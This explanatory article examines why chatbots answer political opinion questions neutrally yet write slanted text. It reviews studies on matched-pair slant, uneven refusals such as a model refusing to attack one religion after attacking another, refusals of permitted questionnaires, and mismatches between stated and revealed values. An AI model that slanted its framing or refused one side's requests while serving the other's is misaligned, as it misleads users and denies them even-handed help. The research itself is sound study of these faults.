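# Why language models give neutral answers on contested questions but can write slanted text

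## What are stated and revealed leanings, and how is a chatbot trained?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many of them take no side when a user asks for their view of a political dispute. Researchers test separately whether they treat both sides alike in the rest of their work.

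Suppose a user asks a chatbot what it thinks of rent control, the legal capping of rents. The chatbot says that people disagree, gives a paragraph each to the tenants' case and the landlords' case, and offers no verdict. The user then asks for a campaign leaflet in favour of rent control and, in otherwise identical words, for a leaflet against it. The leaflet in favour describes a nurse who gets to stay in the street where she grew up. The leaflet against is a flat list of effects on housing supply, with a concession halfway through that many tenants are struggling.

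The chatbot's *stated leaning* is the position it gives when someone asks directly for its opinion, or asks whether it agrees with a statement. In this case it is neutral. Its *revealed leaning* is the position suggested by what it writes, chooses or declines to do when no one has asked for its opinion. The two leaflets suggest a leaning in favour of rent control. Some researchers make nearly the same distinction between *explicit bias*, which appears when a tester asks a model directly about a group or a view, and *implicit bias*, which appears in tasks that don't include such a question.

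One leaflet alone can't show that a model is slanted, because the user asked for a one-sided text and the model's job is to write a rousing leaflet for whichever side the user names. The evidence is the difference between the two leaflets. Two requests that are identical except for the side or group they concern form a *matched pair*, and *slant* means unequal treatment of opposing sides across such pairs. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the analogy of a person who hates cats but dislikes every other animal just as much, and so has no bias against cats in particular. They add that each caveat or less enthusiastic phrase may be defensible on its own, so the pattern shows only when someone looks at many answers together.

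Testers grade the two answers against each other. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran 1,350 matched pairs through several chatbots. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives a low score for even-handedness to a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other. It scores refusals and mentions of the opposing case separately. *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses the same scheme and subtracts the refusal and hedging scores on the "pro" side of a topic from those on the "con" side. A positive result means the "con" request met more resistance.

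A model that fills both leaflets with caveats treats the two sides equally but helps neither campaign, so Phan and colleagues score helpfulness separately from balance of tone. Some of the difference within a single pair could also reflect accuracy, since one side of a dispute may have more good evidence. Averaging over many topics, as Anthropic does, helps with this only if the better evidence is not mostly on one side.

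*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, lists five kinds of bias. They include voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing political requests without good reason. Uneven coverage counts as bias only when the user has not asked for one-sided text. OpenAI grades opinions and coverage separately, so a chatbot could voice no opinion and still do badly on coverage.

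### What the terms owe to economics

"Stated" and "revealed" come from economics, where a stated preference is what people say they would choose and a revealed preference is what their actual choices imply. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to language models. They asked each model about a general principle, such as whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. Then they gave it a concrete case, in which it had to pick "she" or "he" for a nurse or an engineer, and counted a deviation when the choice went against the principle. Both questions were *forced choices*, meaning the model had to pick an option and could not say that it depends. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that this format does not distinguish strong preference from indifference or uncertainty, so the format may account for part of any measured gap between stated and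 revealed preferences.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) criticize that experiment for a different reason in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They argue that a model's answer to a hypothetical dilemma does not reveal a preference, because the dilemma has no consequences for the model. In their own tests, a model picks one of two tasks and then has to do it. The rent-control leaflets would meet only half of this standard, since the chatbot writes them but the user chooses the side. An observer then infers a leaning from how well each leaflet turns out. Because this inference is loose, "leaning" is a safer word than "preference".

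Another limit to the borrowing is that economists have long disagreed about whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice and leaving out mental states, but economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the view that preferences are real phenomena behind the behaviour, as electrons are real although nobody observes them directly. This view is plausible enough for people. When a man's choices contradict his words, his friends suspect that he is hiding something or does not know his own mind.

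A chatbot's output does not have to express an opinion it holds. It may write a warmer leaflet for one side because the campaign literature in its training text was warmer on that side, and its neutral answer may be wording that training rewarded. Neither explanation requires a hidden opinion. Wang and colleagues leave consciousness aside and treat a preference as a stable tendency to choose some options over others. In the same limited sense, a leaning is a regular pattern in a model's output.

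### The stages of training

Developers train a chatbot in stages that use different data and reward different things. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published the training data and intermediate versions along with the finished models.

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or fragment of a word, across a very large body of text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage, from sources that include crawled web pages and scientific papers. Pretraining scores only how well the model predicts the text, whether that text is a manifesto or an encyclopaedia. If the text contains more vivid pleas for rent control than against it, the model gets more practice at producing pleas for it.

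The result is a *base model*, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on chatbot training, gives the example that a base model asked for the capital of France may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. It could likewise continue a question about rent control as an exam paper or a forum argument, which makes its stated leaning hard to measure. A base model may also have already been trained on some instruction data of the kind used to train assistants. Olmo 3's developers deliberately included such data in the additional 100 billion tokens of selected text they trained it on after the main run.

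*Post-training* is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to requests, token by token. InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, needed about 10,000 examples by Lambert's account, most of them written by people. Recent open training recipes use a million or more, and many of the answers come from other chatbots, so a model can learn another company's way of staying neutral.

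Olmo 3's SFT data had 2.1 million examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 302,406 of them under WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT. Three other sets, covering Python problems, tool use and precise instruction-following, make up about a quarter of the total. SFT trains a model to match its examples, so it doesn't directly correct how the model responds to kinds of requests the examples leave out, though habits learned elsewhere may spread to those requests.

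In the next stage, raters see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any new answer a single score. The score reflects whatever made raters prefer one answer to another, which can include politics. The *value gap* is the difference in stance between the preferred and the rejected answer. If the preferred answer favors rent control more than the rejected one in most pairs on the subject, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers that favor it. Raters can also be AI models. Lambert notes that many newer projects use AI feedback because human comparisons are expensive and hard to collect.

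*Preference optimisation* makes preferred kinds of answer more likely and rejected kinds less likely. In PPO, an older method, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm pushes the model toward higher scores while a penalty keeps it from straying far from where it started. DPO, a later method, needs no separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both methods give feedback on whole answers and include answers to avoid, whereas SFT supplies only answers to copy. Lambert links this difference to a practical advantage, that preference training carries over to new domains far better than SFT does. It remains unclear whether what a model learns from opinion questions will carry over to political leaflets.

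Many developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. A leaflet has no checkable answer, so this stage has little direct effect on the politics of the leaflets a model writes. Some developers also train the model's manner. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude for answers that fit a written list of character traits. One trait, which covers subjects such as abortion and gun control, includes the words "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion".

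### Four explanations and what they predict

Four explanations could explain why a model gives a neutral answer but then writes slanted leaflets. The first is *narrow coverage*. Post-training may have taught the model to stay neutral when asked for its opinion, but taught it little about leaflets, summaries or choices on the same topics, so an earlier leaning survives in those tasks. The trait just quoted fits this explanation. Another trait on Anthropic's list, a commitment by Claude to avoid rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views, fits less well because it is a rule about writing.

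*Skewed text* puts the cause earlier. Pretraining text contains more writing for one side, or better writing, and the model reproduces the imbalance.

The *rater views* explanation places the source of the leaning later in training. On this explanation, raters prefer answers that suit their own politics, and preference optimisation passes that preference on to the model. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that OpenAI selected raters for agreement with its researchers' judgements. Roughly half of those raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. It is far from obvious which way such a group would push a leaflet about American rents, and Casper and colleagues say the exact cause of political bias after this training is unclear.

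The remaining possible explanation is *refusal and hedging habits*. The model may have learned to refuse or hedge when a request looks political, which would hide a leaning that appears when a request doesn't trigger the habit. The habit can also produce slant by itself if requests from one side trigger it more often.

| Explanation | Base model | Model after fine-tuning | Tasks absent from post-training | Tasks where the contested topic is not obvious |
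|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow coverage | Any leaning shows in opinions and in writing alike | Neutral on opinion questions; other tasks keep the earlier leaning | Slant remains | Slant remains if the kind of task is new; the visibility of the topic matters little |
| Skewed text | Already slanted, in the same direction as the finished chatbot | Slant keeps its direction | Slant resembles that of the base model | Slant remains, because it comes from associations in the text |
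| Rater views | Little slant, or a different one | Slant appears or shifts toward the raters' views, mainly during preference optimisation | Weaker slant, unless the raters' taste carries over | Weaker slant, because raters had less of a side to notice |
| Refusal and hedging habits | Few refusals or hedges; any leaning is in plain view | Refusals and hedges appear on requests that look political | Hedges appear here too if the topic is plain | Slant is strongest, because nothing sets off the habit |

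Testing the base model is the best way to distinguish the effects of skewed training text from those of raters' views, because raters have not yet influenced it. Narrow coverage and refusal habits are harder to separate. Narrow coverage would make the model's neutrality depend on the kind of task, while refusal habits would make it depend on the topic. Asking for a limerick about rent control would be a fair test if post-training included no political limericks. A slanted limerick would suggest narrow coverage, while a hedged limerick or none at all would suggest a refusal habit.

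Researchers can test such predictions at each stage of post-training on a few open models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists OLMo 2, Apertus 1.5 and Olmo 3 among them, because their developers released a copy of each model after every stage. One branch of Olmo 3 skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. If that branch gave neutral answers, SFT could not be the cause, though the instruction data in its earlier training still could be. Outsiders can study only the finished versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

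An explanation of the slant need not explain the neutral answers. Skewed training text could account for leaflets that lean toward rent control, but on its own it would also skew the chatbot's stated opinion. Raters who favour tenants would have the same effect, unless they also preferred balanced answers to requests for an opinion. Narrow fine-tuning coverage and refusal habits explain the neutral answers but, uneven refusals aside, not why the leaflets lean one way rather than the other. A full account therefore needs both a source for the slant and a reason it doesn't appear in the opinion answers. Tenant-friendly web text combined with fine-tuning that reached only opinion questions would produce the chatbot in the example, as would tenant-friendly raters combined with a habit of hedging.

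## Do models that answer neutrally write slanted text?

Researchers can test whether a chatbot writes slanted text by giving it writing tasks and grading the results. To show a gap between its writing and its stated opinions, they also have to ask the same model what it thinks. Most studies of writing skip that step, and none of those below reports a freely given opinion and a matched pair of writing tasks side by side for the same model. The evidence of slant is therefore much stronger than the evidence of a gap, and the amount of slant found depends heavily on what each study counts.

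### Matched topics, uneven wording

The clearest evidence of slant in recent models comes from Phan and colleagues, who built a benchmark from 50 pairs of topics. Each pair matches a subject that Americans associate with the left with a counterpart on the right, such as socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The researchers wrote five kinds of request for every topic. For example, one tells the model to argue that the subject is good, and another asks for a paragraph on how good it is. Each kind has four versions, which use "good", "bad", "right" or "wrong". Each model therefore had to praise and attack both sides, across 1,000 pairs of requests.

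OpenAI's GPT-5.5 graded all the answers, including its own. For *framing*, it read the two answers in a pair together and looked for 38 techniques of slanted writing. These include loaded words, doubts raised only about one side's facts, and blame placed on people in one answer and on circumstances in the other. It then rated the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For *helpfulness*, it read each answer alone and rated it helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful. The table gives the averages, and higher is better in every column. The last column shows how some of the same models scored when Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test of even-handedness on them.

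| Model | Framing | Helpfulness | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 47.4% | 87.6% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (Mistral AI) | 31.1% | 82.9% | not reported |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
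| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba, a small open model) | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |

Every model scores below 50% on framing. If the three grades count for 100, 50 and 0, a model with a slight bias in every pair would score 50%. GPT-5.5's 38.0% therefore means that its average pair fell somewhere between slight and frequent bias, not that 62% of its pairs were slanted. The score also doesn't show which way a model leans. A model that favoured the left in half the pairs and the right in the other half would score as badly as one that always favoured the left.

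Phan and colleagues call their helpfulness score "Helpfulness Consistency", but it is an average over individual answers, so it doesn't measure whether a model helps both sides equally. A model would score 50% whether it helped the left fully and the right not at all or gave both sides half an answer.

Their main example does lean in one direction, with harsher treatment of Christianity than of Islam. GPT-5.5 received the same hostile question about each religion. On Christianity it listed ten harms, from the cover-up of sexual abuse to colonialism and political authoritarianism, and blamed them on Christianity itself, its teachings and its authorities. On Islam it began, "I can't help with a blanket attack on Islam or any religion." It then made five criticisms, but of narrower targets, such as blasphemy laws "in some countries", extremist movements and patriarchal readings of religious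 texts. It closed by distinguishing criticism of ideas from condemnation of Muslims, and offered to write a strong secular critique.

The refusal covers "any religion", but GPT-5.5 did not apply it to Christianity. The answer on Christianity also has qualifications near the end, where GPT-5.5 credits the religion with inspiring abolitionists and civil rights activists. A developer might also have good reasons to make a model careful about attacks on a religious minority.

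Suppose GPT-5.5 had answered both questions with a paragraph on how complicated religion is. Its framing score would rise because the two answers would match, but its helpfulness score would fall because neither would help the user. Something similar appears in the results for older models. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, has the best framing score of all the commercial models that Phan and colleagues tested, at 48.6%, but a helpfulness score of only 24.4%.

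Phan and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately by adding instructions on political balance to their requests to Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives Claude these instructions when people use it through the company's website. The framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, the helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, and the average of the two barely changed. In the rent-control example, this would mean that the two leaflets became more alike partly because both became weaker.

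The opposite shortcut is to argue forcefully for whatever the user asks. Phan and colleagues expect a model that does this to fail on framing, because each answer would itself be manipulative. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a matched pair, since two equally rousing leaflets do treat the sides alike. In practice, the penalty looks small. On requests to argue a case outright, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5% for helpfulness and 71.0% for framing, the highest framing score for any model on any kind of request. Its framing score fell to 18.0% when users only asked it to say how good or bad something was. GPT-5.5 varied less, scoring 43.0% on framing when it had to argue a case and 27.0% when the user added "Don't hold back!"

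Some of the topic pairs are poorly matched. One pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism, and a writer with no political leaning would find it easier to argue that individualism is good. But a few such pairs among 50 can't account for a score as low as 38%. The choice of grader matters more. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, GPT-5.5's framing score drops to 26.8%, and it falls from third among six commercial models to last. The model that Phan and colleagues retrained ranks first under every grader, but the ranking below it is less stable than they describe. The general finding holds up better than the ranking, because all six commercial models score below 45% on framing under each of the four graders.

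The same researchers asked some of these models a direct question only in a side experiment, where the model had to choose between two American policy proposals and output just the letter of the one it preferred. On a scale built from simulated politicians, with Joe Biden at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7, GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, Claude Opus 4.7 −5.0 and Grok 4.3 +3.0. A forced choice doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 is neutral when a user asks for its view. But Grok 4.3 is the closest of the three to the middle of the scale and has the worst framing score, which suggests that a model's choices can be less slanted than its writing.

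### What the developers' own tests count as bias

Models scored much higher on Anthropic's own matched pairs, which span 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and questions about evidence. In the results, published in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and GPT-5 scored 89%. Only Meta's Llama 4 was far behind, at 66%. Refusals were rare, ranging from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. The test conditions differed slightly, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none.

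The last column of the table shows the same contrast in newer models. GPT-5.5 scores 90% on Anthropic's test and 38.0% on framing, mainly because the two tests grade different things. Anthropic's test compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence of the two answers. Two rent-control leaflets of equal length, each with three solid arguments, could pass even if one told the story of the nurse and the other was dry. The framing score is meant to measure that difference. Phan and colleagues say that Anthropic's test resembles their helpfulness score, on which GPT-5.5 gets 76.3%.

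The content of the requests may add to the difference. Half of the requests in the 50-topic benchmark ask for an attack, and some of the targets are religious or social groups, so a developer's rules about abusive text may apply to only one side of a pair. The scoring scales also differ, so the gap between 90 and 38 should not be treated as an amount of hidden bias.

Anthropic acknowledges that fewer models will pass a test of even-handedness if it includes more dimensions, and that a test of length alone would miss differences in how persuasive the words are. It calls its own criteria a "happy medium". The high scores do not seem to come from a lenient grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the pairs in a sample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But both models followed the same instructions, so both will miss anything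 the instructions leave out.

Anthropic's tasks include both direct questions of the form "would you support..." and requests for essays, and the same models were given both. Comparing their results on the two would help show whether models that answer neutrally also write slanted text, but the published scores are averaged over all task types, so they don't allow this comparison.

OpenAI's test consists of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. The charged liberal question on border policy is about why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins, "Our country is being invaded". A version of GPT-5 grades each answer separately, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means a great deal of bias.

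OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two of its older models, and scores about 30% lower for GPT-5. Even the reference answers that the company prepared as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones.

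This design would miss the slanted leaflets, because OpenAI does not count one-sidedness that the user asked for and never compares an answer with its counterpart. A persuasive leaflet for rent control would pass even if the leaflet against it were weak. The test does cover stated opinions, though. When bias appeared, the three most common forms were the model presenting a political view as its own, uneven coverage, and language that amplified the user's anger. So the test found small lapses in both opinions and coverage, rather than neutral opinions alongside slanted coverage.

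OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses to non-political requests, such as those for recipes or spreadsheet formulas, and OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. The estimate doesn't give the share of political requests that get a biased answer, which would be more useful.

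### Default stances in ordinary writing tasks

Many users name a subject but not a side, so the model has to pick an angle. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) measured which angle it picks. They took 3,916 request patterns, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues from real conversations between people and chatbots. They then combined 1,000 of the patterns with every issue in neutral, favourable and hostile wording, making 636,000 requests. Another language model rated each resulting text on a five-point scale from wholly in favour to wholly against. It confused "wholly" with "mostly" fairly often, but almost never mistook a text in favour for one against.

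The researchers say that a model has a clear stance on an issue when at least half of the neutrally worded requests about it produce texts in the same category. All ten models they tested had a clear stance on at least 70% of the issues. That figure overstates how often the models write slanted text, because "neutral" is one of the categories. GPT-4o-mini had a clear stance on 180 issues, which was neutral on 69 and leaned one way on 111. Some of that slant is welcome, because 25 of the 212 issues concern hateful ideologies or crimes such as domestic violence, and few people want balanced texts about those.

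On issues that divide Americans, GPT-4o-mini wrote neutrally about the ethics of abortion but consistently in favour of gender-inclusive language and of cutting carbon emissions. Röttger and colleagues compared the models on 20 issues with American voters who had answered questions on the website iSideWith. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on all but three. Democrats on the site were almost evenly split on the death penalty, while every model leaned clearly against it. The 20 issues are not a representative sample of American politics, the site's users chose to take part, and eight of the ten models were tested in 2024.

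Röttger and colleagues also told the models which side to take. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently in favour on 167 issues when the prompt's wording was favourable and consistently against on 197 when it was hostile. The more often the models wrote wholly favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often they wrote wholly hostile ones on request (correlation −0.58 across issues). This resembles the example of the two leaflets, where a default leaning makes one side's request harder to fulfil. The study didn't include direct questions, so it doesn't show whether the models would have declined to give an opinion on gender-inclusive language.

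A follow-up study, *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026), repeated the exercise in English and Chinese. It tested two American and two Chinese models on 60 issues from American and Chinese news, again without asking for opinions. On issues that concern China, DeepSeek-V3 wrote wholly favourable texts 10.9% of the time in English and 30.2% of the time in Chinese. For the American model Llama 3.3, the share rose from 7.0% to 16.7%. Averaged over all the issues, the language of the request made slightly more difference than the model's country of origin. It is therefore risky to assume that every task will reveal the same leaning in a model.

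#### The Swedish election study

A later study suggests otherwise. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the IssueBench method to Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They created requests in Swedish by combining 77 writing tasks, three wordings and 107 policy proposals, most of which came from popular online questionnaires that match voters with parties. Six models produced 148,302 responses. According to Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and only Grok stood out.

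In the paper, the model behind ChatGPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals when the requests were neutrally worded. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Grok 4.3 was almost as close to the Moderates, the centre-right prime minister's party. Fewer than 1% of the responses were refusals.

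One proposal would introduce a third legal gender, and another would repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. A person with settled views on gender law would be unlikely to support both, but the five models other than Grok supported them about equally, with average scores of +0.827 and +0.789 on a scale from −2 to +2. Grok took the conservative position on both, scoring −0.459 on the third gender and +1.922 on repeal. It also wrote in favour of making health and school staff report undocumented migrants (+1.216), while the other models averaged close to zero on that issue. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects Grok's results with Elon Musk's stated wish to bring it closer to his own political views.

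The support for both proposals also reveals a weakness in the study's design. Its "neutral" requests already contain the proposal, as in an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". A model that simply follows instructions will argue for any proposal it is given, which would help to explain why no model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals. A user who asked for that essay might also reasonably find a balanced text, like those from ChatGPT's model, unhelpful.

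The finding about parties has a similar problem. Bruinsma and colleagues score each party's position on each proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2 and measure how far the model's average answer is from it. A model that averaged 0 on every proposal would be 1 away from a party's mild answers and 2 away from its strong ones, so its average distance from every party would be between 1 and 2. The closest party would be the one with the mildest answers, regardless of its politics. All the distances in the study are in this range, between 1.45 and 1.92. A position in the middle could therefore reflect real balance, a habit of agreeing with left-wing and right-wing proposals alike, or both.

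Neither problem makes the Swedish result evidence of slant. Agreeing with everyone's proposals is a form of equal treatment, and the five models looked even-handed in the gender comparison. But the study measures which side a text takes, not how well it argues. When the request named a side, the models took it in 83% to 93% of favourable requests and 97% to 99% of hostile ones, but a half-hearted essay would count as a success if it took the requested side. The Swedish texts could therefore contain the kind of uneven wording that Phan and colleagues found on American topics without any effect on the scores. The human check of the automatic grading was also unfinished when the paper came out.

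Nobody asked the six models for their own views, so the study can't measure a gap either. In *Researchers* (2026), the University of Copenhagen in neighbouring Denmark said that popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when users ask whom to vote for. If the six models also did this, their stated leaning would be stronger than their revealed one. However, the countries and parties differ, so this is only a possibility.

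### News articles and quotations

Summarising gives a model less freedom than writing an essay does, and it seems to produce less slant. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models write neutral summaries of centrist news reports on 1,018 political events. They then measured how close in meaning each summary was to articles on the same event from a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet. Most summaries were about equally close to both. Gemini's were slightly closer to the right-leaning articles than the other models' were, but the largest difference between any two models was very small, at 0.14 standard deviations.

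This result is encouraging for a common task, but the test was limited. The source was a centrist article and the instructions asked for neutrality, so the models had little opportunity to slant the text. Articles about the same event also share most of their content, so a loaded verb or a buried objection may barely change an overall similarity score. The experiment did not ask the models for their political opinions.

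In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) tested the same seven models on both kinds of task. They first made each model choose between a left-wing and a right-wing statement, asking which one it agreed with, found more persuasive or would vote for. Then they gave each model ten interview statements on a topic and asked for a news article. The mix of speakers ranged from nine left-wing and one right-wing, through an even split, to one left-wing and nine right-wing. Under the instructions, the journalist did not have to be neutral but must not distort what people had said. The models wrote 10,850 articles on 31 topics.

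The two measures disagreed, but unlike the chatbot with the rent-control leaflets, the models were less one-sided in their writing than in their choices. GPT-4o chose the left-wing statement 98% of the time, yet 47% of its articles leaned right. A DeepSeek model chose the left-wing statement 95% of the time, and 62% of its articles leaned left. The most likely reason is that the articles had to draw on the interviews, which were balanced across the whole experiment. When a topic had five speakers on each side, only 11% of articles on average were neutral, but the models had just been told that the articles didn't have to be neutral.

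The quotations are more worrying. Yoo and Shin found that 33% to 38% of them, depending on the model, gave a left-wing speaker a right-wing view or the reverse. These reversals amount to slant if they favor one side. GPT-4o's were nearly balanced, with 52% turning a right-wing speaker into a left-wing one, so the main fault is inaccuracy. With the DeepSeek model the share was 67%, a clear tilt to the left. GPT-4o graded all the articles, including its own. Its labels matched those of two human graders almost perfectly on a sample of 150, but all 150 were about immigration and came from a single model.

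Models' stated positions also poorly predict how they behave in a different task. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three political questionnaires. Almost all of the models scored as left-wing and socially liberal on the best-known one, the Political Compass. The models then labelled the bias of 1,063 news articles on a seven-step scale from far left to far right. Their questionnaire results did not significantly predict their labelling errors. It is easier to keep politics out of labelling than out of writing, because the model only has to choose a category, so the result is more relevant to using chatbots to monitor press bias than to using them to write articles.

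## How much of the gap comes from the way it is measured?

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT describes itself as a language model with no political views when a user asks for its politics, but usually comes out on the left when researchers give it a political questionnaire. Both findings concern stated answers, but the model could decline the direct question, while most questionnaires leave no room to decline. Yoo and Shin's choice questions, for instance, gave the models no neutral option. Some of the apparent gap between a chatbot's opinions and its writing may therefore come from the difference between these two ways of asking for its opinion.

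### Declining to answer and having to choose

Some models abstain even when the instructions forbid it. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 72 models the questionnaire of Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. The only permitted answers were yes, rather yes, rather no and no. Gemini 3.1 Pro still refused 83.6% of the questions, and Barmettler excluded it along with three other models that refused more than a quarter. The results cover 66 models and leave out those that refused most often.

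How often Gemini refused to answer also depended on details that have little to do with politics. Barmettler asked it in German to vote on Swiss referendums. It refused 98% of the time when given only a short summary, but 13% of the time when given the full official booklet. With the summary in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, it refused 54% of the time.

The models that answered Smartvote generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens. The forced format probably didn't cause this lean, because free answers lean the same way. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) places eight models on the political compass according to which arguments they cover, put first and develop at length in their answers. All eight came out left-wing and socially liberal on each measure, though the size of the lean varied. GPT-4o opened 61% of its answers on the economic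 axis with the left-wing side, compared with 52% for Grok 4.

Two forced-choice tests can also give conflicting results. Barmettler had eight leading models vote yes or no on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. On the Smartvote questionnaire, these models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party. On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict the direction of its votes, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

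Barmettler's preferred explanation is that the questionnaire covers principles, while the referendums concern specific bills with costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most bills will agree with them less even if it hasn't become more right-wing. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at almost the same rate.

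The models may also have shifted toward the centre because they had memorised the real results. GPT-5.4's votes matched those results 97.9% of the time, and its training data probably included news coverage of many of them. Memorisation could explain the shift if centrist parties were on the winning side more often than left-wing ones, although Barmettler argues that it can't. For two of the models, Barmettler could compare votes held before and after their release. Neither did significantly worse on the later votes, but there were only eight of those.

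### Sixteen values and three formats

The most direct test of how format affects the gap concerns general values, such as privacy and truthfulness, rather than political positions. It builds on an experiment from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), in which Chiu, Wang and colleagues took 16 values from the principles Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. To get a stated ranking, they put 1,200 questions to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the form "Which is more important to uphold", followed by two values.

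For the revealed ranking, the models faced 3,000 dilemmas from the AIRiskDilemmas collection. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI is exaggerating how well an experimental drug works. Reporting this upholds truthfulness, while keeping quiet protects terminally ill children who would die without the drug. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. Chiu and colleagues turned the wins and losses into a ranking with the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players.

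The two rankings had a *rank correlation* of −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This measure is 1 when two orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With only 16 values, neither figure differs clearly from zero, so the stated ranking was close to useless for predicting the choices. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but first when choosing.

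Part of that mismatch may come from comparing a general question about a value with a specific situation. A dilemma can include details such as whose medical records would be exposed, which a question about "privacy" in general leaves out. Most actions also have several values behind them, so a choice can be counted in favor of privacy when another value was the reason for it.

*Mind the Gap* repeats the comparison with 24 models and three formats:

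- Models had to choose in both the stated questions and the dilemmas, as in the original experiment. The correlation varied widely from model to model.
- Models could answer the stated questions with "equal preference" or "depends", but still had to choose in the dilemmas. The correlation rose markedly, and for Llama-3.1-405B it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7.
- Models could give neutral answers in both. For many of them, the correlation fell to around zero or below.

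When the format allowed neutral answers, they made up between 48.2% and 100% of a model's stated answers. In the dilemmas, Llama models mostly kept choosing a side, while 8-billion-parameter Mistral models abstained almost every time. The researchers left neutral answers out when they built the rankings, which explains much of the pattern.

Suppose, for example, that a model's forced choices in dilemmas put privacy first, truthfulness second and creativity third. A tester then asks it to compare each pair of values ten times. It always puts privacy and truthfulness above creativity. Between privacy and truthfulness, it gives a firm answer only twice, both times for privacy. If it has to choose in the other eight cases, it picks truthfulness six times and privacy twice, perhaps because truthfulness was listed first. Truthfulness then wins 16 of its 20 comparisons and privacy wins 14, so truthfulness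 tops the stated ranking.

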